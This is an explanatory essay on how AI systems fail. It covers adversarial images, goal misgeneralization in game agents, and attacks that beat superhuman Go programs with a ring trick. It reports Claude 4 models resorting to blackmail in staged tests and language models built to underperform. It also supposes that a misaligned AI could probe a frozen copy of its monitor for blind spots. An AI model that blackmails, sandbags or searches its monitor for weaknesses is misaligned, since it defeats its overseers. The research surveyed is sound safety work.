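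He also built a dataset with nothing subtle to learn. The pictures were all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could tell them apart even if an attacker changed every pixel value by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But a network trained until it also fitted the wrong labels switched its answer on almost any test picture after a change of 0.01. When he stopped the training early, the network was robust. The first network's failure is ordinary overfitting, in which a network memorizes accidents of its training data.

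In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors replied that they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argued that fixing every bug would still leave classifiers vulnerable, because the predictive patterns would remain. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account of why attacks carry over from one network to another, since the attacks from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that failed to fool it.

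Both kinds of weakness therefore exist, and the search method affects which kind an attacker finds. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls blind spots specific to one set of weights "adversarial bugs". Researchers still disagree about how useful the invisible patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn representations from them alone that work well beyond the labelling task in which Ilyas and colleagues found them.

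### Defences up to 2026

The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter pictures to fool the network during training and teach it the correct labels. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it to cut their network's error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network still made its remaining mistakes with high confidence.

Progress since then has been slow. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini counted about nine thousand papers in ten years and said the best results on CIFAR-10 had plateaued. He also showed how unreliable published defences can be. One from a leading security conference classified 92% of ordinary pictures correctly, and its accuracy appeared to rise under attack. Carlini changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

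*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared ordinary models with 186 attack-resistant ones from a public ranking with entries up to 2024. The most resistant CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The resistant model's accuracy fell to 75.28% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the 30 resistant models averaged 73.12% without an attack and 46.69% with one, even though the attacker could change each pixel value only half as much.

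Resistance to small changes also does not make a classifier categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of resistant ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The people mostly agreed with one another, but each of the four classifiers matched their choices about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

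The average of one half follows from the design, because exactly one of the two classifiers can match a person's choice on each picture. But the result shows that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 resistant models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These models have learned categories related to the human ones, but with different boundaries.

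### A failed skill or a failed objective

Readers disagreed about the misclassified panda in the comments on *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik's 2019 post separating robust capabilities from robust alignment. One reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also a failure of objective. Another offered the panda, arguing that a classifier has no inner optimization process that could be aimed at the wrong thing. The first reader still asked why the mistake didn't count as a failure of objective, if the objective was to classify pandas accurately.

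A former doctoral student of the roboticist Anca Dragan replied that if the mistake was not a failure of skill, the designers' measure was at fault. A classifier gets its best training score by using fragile patterns, and the score does not reward full robustness. That makes the panda a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops tracking what people care about once it is optimized. The commenter thought robots that plan by searching through possible actions were a clearer example of failed skill. In unfamiliar surroundings, the search is often too hard, and the robot does badly even by the reward its designers wrote down. The commenter thought that describing such a robot as succeeding at some other goal, though always possible, went too far.

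One way to decide is to apply Shah and colleagues' test of capability, which is whether a better instruction or a little extra training would be enough. An ordinary classifier takes no instructions, and making it resistant requires a great deal of training. Three of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues used to make their pictures had gone through the training data 300 times under attack, and even the best of the four got only 62.3% of pictures right under a standard attack. By this test, the ordinary classifier lacks the skill of recognizing pandas as people do, so "breakdown" is the better label. "Incoherent" fits less well because the mistakes are far from random. They follow real patterns in the data, and other networks make them too.

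Neither reading suggests that the classifier would seek power. It receives one picture, returns one set of probabilities and stops. However well it has learned the wrong concept, it has no aim that lasts beyond the picture and no plan that power could serve. Only the attacker plans ahead, but a wrong label can still do serious harm if a car or a weapon acts on it.

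## Game-playing agents that kept their skills and lost the goal

A model's skill and goal are easier to tell apart when it plays a video game than when it classifies pictures, because a game takes a long series of moves. An agent that can no longer play looks different from one that plays well but heads for the wrong place. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues used games to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally for the first time in deep reinforcement learning.

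### A coin at the end of every level

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The agent trained on 100,000 levels generated by a program, so it had to learn to dodge and jump in general rather than memorize a route. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

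For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still handled the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The training reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The agent did pick up some coins in the test, mostly by accident. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents and found that making the coin invisible barely changed the scores. In the original experiment, the agent missed the coin slightly less often than a player that couldn't see it would have, so it may have kept a weak attraction to coins.

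In this game, the failure was easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often, and increasing that share reduced the failure further. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, and their agent then went for coins wherever they were.

A CoinRun agent can also break down. In slides on the work, Langosco and colleagues change the contrast of the screen, and the agent's skills fail to carry over. CoinRun shows that this failure is different from pursuing the wrong goal, but it can't show that wrong goals do more harm, because an agent that gets stuck and an agent that runs past the coin both earn nothing.

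### Mazes, keys and chests

In a second game the agent is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese always lay in the upper right corner during training, and when Langosco and colleagues moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They then trained other agents with the cheese scattered over a region around the corner. These agents kept relying on location, though it was now an unreliable guide, until the region was quite large.

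In another maze experiment, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so position gave no clue to the goal. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where the line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek the colour or the shape, which the training left ambiguous.

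In the third game, keys and chests, the agent collects keys and uses one to open each chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys the agent is carrying.

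Agents collect keys more often than they open chests, so an agent that values keys gets more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues suspect that agents tend to learn such substitutes because they are simpler or more frequent than the real goal. They compare this with evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care about food and love.

A similar fixation can come from a faulty reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an agent in the game Montezuma's Revenge that has to climb a ladder to fetch a key. The agent was trained on a reward learned by another model, and it received that reward for being close to success, so it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Anyone watching only the play could easily mistake this failure for the key collector's.

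### An actor and a critic that disagree

The agents in these experiments have an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the actor's learning. Langosco and colleagues checked what the CoinRun critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference, so the critic had apparently learned to value the wall where the coin had been during training.

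The actor could also have been heading for the wall, since "go right" and "go to the wall" produce the same behavior in an ordinary level. To distinguish them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or come back. The actor instead passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

So the actor had learned a different substitute goal than the critic that trained it. An actor might still learn the wrong goal from a critic with the right one, so improving the critic may not be enough. The result also helps answer the objection that several goals fit the same behaviour, because a well-chosen test can rule out a rival explanation.

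### A toy calculation of agency

An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the agent explanation (p_agt) of a record of behaviour with the device explanation (p_dev) under the paper's formal definition.

Imagine a player in an empty corridor who takes ten steps, each to the left or the right. If it is an agent, it wants to reach one end or the other, with equal probability, and steps towards its goal 90% of the time. If it is a device, it steps at random. Suppose all ten steps go right:

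p_agt = ½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.174

p_dev = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

This walk is about 180 times more likely under the agent model than under the device model. If five steps go right and five go left, p_agt falls to 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000006, while p_dev stays at 0.001, so the walk is about 165 times more likely under the device model.

A problem arises when the evaluator adds two more devices, "always step right" and "always step left", and treats the three as equally likely. For the walk of ten steps to the right, p_dev rises to about ⅓, and the device explanation is favored by roughly two to one. In an empty corridor, an agent whose goal is the right end and an agent with a habit of stepping right behave the same way. Obstacles help distinguish them, because "always step right" fails at the first pit. A longer rule could handle every pit and enemy, but it would be one of an enormous number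 of possible rules, so it would add very little to the average.

Langosco and colleagues did the calculation for paths through a 20-by-20 grid. They counted every accessible square as a possible goal, and each move by their devices depended on the type of square straight ahead. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
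|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Begins somewhere new and wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal in its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

For the path to the old place, the gap of 15.9 means that the agent explanation is about 8 million times more probable than the device explanation. For the wandering path, the device explanation is more probable. These cases are clear-cut because the researchers constructed each path to represent one kind of failure. The formula can tell these paths apart, but the calculation doesn't test it on the messier behaviour of a trained network.

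The other half of the definition, low reward in the new setting, is looser. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define "low", so people could disagree about whether an agent that missed one coin in five meets the definition.

### One agent, both failures

Shah and colleagues found the cleanest comparison of the two failures in an agent that another team had built to learn by watching others. The agent moves through a 3D world with obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode. It receives a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting an incorrect one, and it can see the rewards it has received. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order and disappeared partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

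When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, did nothing coherent and earned no points. In a separate test, they left the view alone and replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still avoided the obstacles as well as before, but it followed the anti-expert from one wrong sphere to the next, and its score fell further and further below zero. This was much worse than an agent with no skill would have done, since doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

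Since the network and the reward scheme were the same in both tests, this is good evidence that competence can increase harm. The amount of harm depends on the partner, though. The anti-expert was close to an attacker because it chose the worst order available, and an agent following a partner that chose a less harmful order would have lost less. A sceptic could also say that the agent lacked a skill, since its partner had always been right in training and the agent had never needed to learn when to stop trusting it.

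In another experiment, Shah and colleagues kept the environment the same and changed only the episode length. An agent in a grid collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present and shields were useful, and then let it play for 200. Once it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields, which left it with fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the grid without monsters and didn't make this mistake.

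A related experiment tests whether continual training corrects such mistakes. An agent earns a reward for every tree it chops, and trees grow back more slowly when fewer are standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. In a version where a bare forest could not regrow, the agent cut down every tree and had nothing left to learn from.

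### A language model that asked what 6 was

The paper's language-model example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples of simple sums. Each sum contained two unknown letters, and each example showed the computer requesting both values before giving the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns well. But when the sum was 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6 and gave the answer, 8, only after receiving that value.

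Besides the ten examples, the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. The model behaved as though its goal was to ask at least one question before answering. Calling this a goal somewhat overstates it, because a habit copied from the examples explains the behavior about as well, and the episode ended after one unnecessary question. Still, the case shows that the same ambiguity can arise from a prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

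### Would anyone deploy such an agent?

All these agents pursue shallow goals over short episodes. The experiments support one premise of the argument about power-seeking, that an agent can remain skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, but they provide almost no evidence about the rest of it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples don't show how often training goes wrong in this way.

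In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the evidence for goal misgeneralization speculative. Every example she had found came from a demonstration, and the difference between training and test was sometimes very crude. She knew of no real-world harm from goal misgeneralization. Researchers could observe only what the systems did, so they couldn't establish that any system had learned a goal.

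Hadshar's most interesting objection is that a wrong goal often makes a system less capable too. She cites a classifier for skin tumours that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. On more varied photographs, it would fail at spotting malignant tumours. Developers would presumably notice this, so she argues that systems with very wrong goals are unlikely to be deployed.

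This is right about any fault that ordinary testing exposes. But the tumour classifier fails only when the test photographs differ from the training ones in the relevant way, and the CoinRun agent would pass every test in which the coin lay at the end of the level. Developers would filter out the obvious faults and be left with the ones their tests missed. It is hard to tell from games how bad those could be. Hadshar acknowledges that the evidence might be weak only because the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show the problem.

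### What decides which goal an agent learns

A rule of thumb for predicting which substitute goal an agent will learn can work in one experiment and fail in the next. The maze with the yellow gem suggests that agents favour colour over shape, but the agents that Brown and Young trained to find coloured shapes in mazes, also from images, mostly generalized by shape.

Within a single family of agents, the outcome was much more predictable. Brown and Young built a simple model of how training changes the value an agent puts on each colour and shape. The model used 57 fitted numbers shared across 298 agents and predicted their choices well. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the choices of agents trained in two.

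Agents trained in two stages kept some of their earlier preferences, even for features that played no part in the later stage. If the new target shared a feature with the old one, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Retraining an agent on the right goal may therefore leave traces of the wrong one. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single network design, so their results may not hold for other training runs or designs.

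Barzdukas and colleagues offer a mathematical account of how training selects among ready-made behaviours. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies,

π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x),

where wᵢ is the share of policy i, and reinforcement learning changes only the shares. They prove that every policy with less than the highest training reward fades to nothing. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, whichever starts with the larger share steadily increases its lead. "Get the coin" and "go right" tie in just this way when the coin is always at the end. If CoinRun agents were mixtures of this kind, which nobody has shown, a small initial lean towards going right would grow during training.

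The same team built language models that behave this way on purpose. One received questions under six labels, and after reinforcement learning on any three, it refused to answer questions under the other three. Another received questions marked with years. Training on 2025 questions improved its answers for 2025 but left it underperforming on 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 questions did not improve its answers for 2027. A developer who retrained such a model on each new year's data would fix its performance for that year but not for the next.

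### Training on the levels that tell goals apart

Random coins in 2% of levels were enough for CoinRun, but the share needed differs between games. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three maze games similar to the ones above and varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games kept learning the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%, while 1% was enough in the third.

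Part of the reason is arithmetic. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of levels tell the two goals apart, an agent that scores nothing on those levels but plays perfectly on the rest loses at most α on average. Real training stops a little short of the best possible average, by some amount ε. If α is no larger than ε, the agent with the wrong goal scores well enough that training may settle on it. For example, with α at 2% and ε at 3%, a mouse that always goes to the corner would score well enough.

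Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to reduce regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. A second program searches for the levels with the largest regret and gives the agent more of them. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it keeps getting such levels until it stops ignoring the cheese. They prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this measure also comes within ε of the best possible score on the intended goal, for any mix of the available levels.

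The methods fell short of the theorem in practice, though they usually beat ordinary training. The best one worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but only when it had the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse in keys and chests than ordinary training did. The search also needs a way to reach the revealing levels, and the reward has to be correct on them. A game designer can arrange both, but that is much harder for the developers of an assistant that will work in offices they have never seen.

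### Gaps in a language model's safety training

Developers of commercial language models have run into a version of the same problem. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in staged tests, for example by resorting to blackmail. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, while the tests had them act as agents with tools. The researchers concluded that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the models relied on what they had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

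Hadshar expects developers to notice badly wrong goals before deployment. Anthropic did find the problem when it assessed the models during training, but they still reached the public. The models were useful in ordinary work, so the problem had not ruined their capability in the way her argument requires.

Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios like the tests, and its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gives careful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, produced the same improvement even though the conversations look little like the tests. The model trained on them also did best overall on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

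Good results on a familiar test can be misleading, as they can in CoinRun. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

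## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

The agents that ran past the coin had modest skills, so their failures don't show whether much greater skill would have helped. KataGo, a free Go program, plays far better than any human. People can still beat it with a trick learned from game records, and a novice can easily learn to avoid it.

### Liberties, eyes and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because an enemy stone played into either eye would have no liberties. When two enemy groups trap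 each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties.

An encircling group is a chain of stones that surrounds some enemy stones and joins itself to form a ring. Even when the ring appears to have trapped the stones inside, it can run out of liberties and be captured if those stones are safe and the opponent also closes in from outside.

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who will win. A search then plays those moves out and applies the network to the positions that follow. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

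### Training a program to beat one opponent

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, in games against a copy of KataGo that no longer learned. A self-taught Go program normally predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, but the adversary used KataGo's. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but the attack did not use its weights directly.

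The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game to the full-strength KataGo, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions from KataGo's published training history. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later they let KataGo search more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo trained on, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. The adversary took one corner and left stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed before removing them. The adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a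 move could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A new adversary, trained against the patched program, found the ring trick. It gets KataGo to form a large ring, surrounds the ring from outside, and fills its liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring, when it can no longer save it.

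This adversary needed about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also worked against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Longer search helps KataGo against the adversary, but the benefit grows very slowly. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, while the adversary used only 600 visits.

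The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. A program that had become stronger than KataGo would also have beaten the amateurs, so this is good evidence that the adversary exploits one particular weakness.

Other superhuman programs have the weakness too. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs and should win almost no games against programs this strong.

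People can also carry out the trick unaided. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone. The Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but KataGo gave him a two-stone head start. There was no reported use of the trick in that match.

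### A count that goes round in circles

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so within each layer, a point on the board received information mainly from the points next to it. Information about a long group therefore had to travel along it step by step. Wu suggests that the network learned something like a relay, in which it adds each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and passes the total to the other.

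An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a row of 20 stones has three liberties, one near the left end and two near the right. A stone in the middle, with no liberties of its own, receives a count of 1 from the left and 2 from the right, which add up to the correct total of 3.

Now suppose the 20 stones form a ring, again with three liberties. The counts never reach an end, so they keep circulating and pick up the same liberties on every lap. If a count moves one stone per layer, a lap takes 20 layers:

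| Layers | Count from one side | Count from the other side | Total (correct answer: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 60 | 9 | 9 | 18 |

If the stones inside the ring have five liberties, the ring is losing the race 3 to 5. But the network's count puts the ring ahead 18 to 5, so defending it seems unnecessary.

A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which would take up more of the network. Training provides little incentive to learn such a method, since Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers are enough to span them.

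This is Wu's hypothesis, and nobody has confirmed it, though he was more than 70% confident that the general picture was right. In RobertJasiek's Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a sceptic asked how he could know what the network had learned, and Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!"

Wu did have evidence that rings are the trigger. KataGo also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows which groups it rates as safe. Wu edited many positions one feature at a time. The big mistakes appeared when he added a connection that closed a ring and disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner stones were still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared a ring with a position that differed by one stone, and found that a few channels in the network's 26th layer responded very differently. Neither result shows that the network counts anything twice.

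The simple version of the hypothesis is also weakened by the fact that KataGo's network receives liberty counts as part of its input, as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* points out, so it has less need to work them out by relay. In the comments there, Wu recommended that researchers look for overcounted eyes instead. Counting one eye twice would make a doomed ring look certain to survive, because a group with two eyes is safe whatever surrounds it. Overcounting liberties would have less predictable effects, because a group with many liberties may still be in trouble.

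### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After more training against the hardened networks, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

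Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained the defender and the attacker in turn for nine rounds, so that the defender met a series of new attacks. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design in which any point can draw on information from any other in a single step. New attackers beat all three:

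| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack, with no ring | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Bigger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring round a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, with many stones one move from capture | 512 | 81% |
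| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the attacks took relatively little compute. The gift attack took 6% as much compute as training its victim. Another attacker, which went from winning no games against a hardened KataGo to winning 92%, took 8% as much compute as the defence.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. Wu reported in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that the network's outputs in these positions stayed the same when he changed the rule. The rule almost never matters in ordinary play, so the network had apparently learned to ignore it. The danger is only two or three moves ahead, and a longer search often finds it.

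After nine rounds of defence, the final defender beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker used 26% of the defender's compute and won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A fresh attacker that had seen none of the earlier rounds needed less than 5% of the defender's compute to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it won only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made attacks take more compute, and it stopped some of them when the defender searched longer.

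It did not teach the defender what a ring is. The rings in successive rounds differed mainly in size, position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues report that these differences are subtle to people and make defending no harder, but the defender learned to handle each new kind of ring without reliably handling the next. Wu lists many more ways such fights can vary, including how many liberties each group has and whether the ring has an eye. The possible combinations far outnumber the examples that any of these defences provided.

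### What causes the weakness

To test whether convolutions caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch by self-play until it played at about the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. Attackers still beat it with rings. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against convolutional KataGo networks, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness, although it could still arise through a relay in KataGo. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions it misjudges.

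A later experiment casts doubt on self-play as the whole cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Yan-Ru Ju and colleagues trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other included some transformer layers. They had each network play the old ring adversary from positions that already contained a ring. The adversary succeeded 70% of the time against the convolutional network, which had never played against itself, and 24% of the time against the mixed one.

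The weakness has therefore appeared in networks with and without convolutions, and with and without self-play training. All of them learned from games in which large rings are very rare, so scarce data is the best remaining explanation, though a network's design can evidently make the problem worse. The mixed network looks promising, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it, and every earlier defence failed that test.

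David Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples. He was speaking on the All Things Go podcast, in a conversation that Go Magic adapted as *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. People usually understand the idea of a ring after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of nearly every variation.

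KataGo has since adopted transformer networks of its own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train a ring attacker against them.

### The right goal and one false belief

When KataGo falls for the ring trick, it keeps making the small, unhurried moves that suit a program with a safe lead. Its goal hasn't changed and its moves aren't random. If the ring were safe, those moves would usually be good enough to win. The fault is one false belief, that the ring will survive. "Belief" here means only an estimate that the program uses to choose its moves, which can be seen in KataGo's predictions of who will own each point.

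This failure fits neither standard category well. It is closer to a breakdown than to a wrong goal, because KataGo lacks the skill of judging large rings. Shah and colleagues' test of capability is whether a little extra training would be enough. The result here is mixed, because a small amount of training protects KataGo against a known attack but not against the next variation. But unlike the 3D-game agent that got stuck when its view was upside down, KataGo keeps playing coherently. It also makes the same mistake in game after game, so measuring how much errors vary between attempts would miss the problem.

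KataGo's mistake resembles that of the classifier that calls a panda a gibbon. It seems to have learned a concept of a safe group that agrees with the real one almost everywhere in normal play. Some alignment researchers hope that different learners will converge on the same natural concepts. Several readers of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* took KataGo as evidence against this, since few concepts are as clearly defined as a liberty. Wu replied that there are two simple ways to count liberties, one mathematically neater and the other easier for a network to compute, and that they rarely give different results in ordinary games. CoinRun's training levels had the same kind of ambiguity.

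The rules of Go decided who had won each of KataGo's training games, so its flawed concept of safety distorted its beliefs but not its goal. If a system's goal depended on a learned concept such as honesty, a similar error would distort the goal itself. How easily a capable system could exploit such errors in a learned reward model is a separate dispute.

### Could people count on such flaws?

Very high average skill evidently doesn't guarantee good play in the worst case, even in Go, which should have been one of the easiest places to make a system reliable. The rules allow only a limited set of moves, programs train against an opponent in every game, and the best ones play far better than people. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

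The Go results make it plausible that a hostile superhuman AI would have blind spots, since researchers kept finding new ones in Go programs after each repair. Perhaps people could defeat such an AI by exploiting a blind spot, as the ring trick does in Go, but finding one in time would be much harder.

The attackers had advantages that a hostile system would not willingly give them. They could query the network on any position and lose any number of games without consequence. Their opponent never learned from a defeat, so a trick that worked once would work again. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while attackers are still looking for an exploit. A hostile system might update itself in a similar way, or look for its own blind spots before anyone else did.

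Access to the particular system matters less than this suggests, because the ring trick works on other programs too. In about 2020 or 2021, Wu found that Leela Zero and ELF misjudged rings, before anyone had trained an adversary to exploit the mistake. People have since used the trick against several other programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. A developer would also normally have frozen copies of its own system and could train attackers against them in advance.

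But a Go attacker can practise the real contest and get a clear result. Developers can't safely stage a real attempt to take control, so they would not know whether a trick found in a simulation would work outside it. The hostile system would also have some influence over what kind of contest took place, whereas KataGo had to answer each of the adversary's moves on the same board and could not leave the game or change its rules.

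An attacker can also find blind spots by searching for them. Wang and colleagues warn of similar failures in automated trading and driverless vehicles, which an attacker could exploit to harm the public. An AI that developers use to monitor another AI may have blind spots too. A misaligned system that could query a fixed copy of its monitor could search for them much as the adversary searched for KataGo's.

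## Language models talked out of their safety training

Someone jailbreaking a language model usually wants it to work well, unlike someone attacking a Go program, who wants it to play badly. A broken model can't give a useful answer to a forbidden request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) makes a similar distinction between jailbreaks, which draw out abilities that the developers wanted to restrict, and most earlier adversarial attacks, which cause errors. On this view, a jailbroken model is a working system that answers requests it should have refused, but this is true only if the model's ability survives the attack, and early jailbreaks often damaged it.

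### Two causes

Developers train a chatbot first to predict a huge and varied body of text, then to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process.

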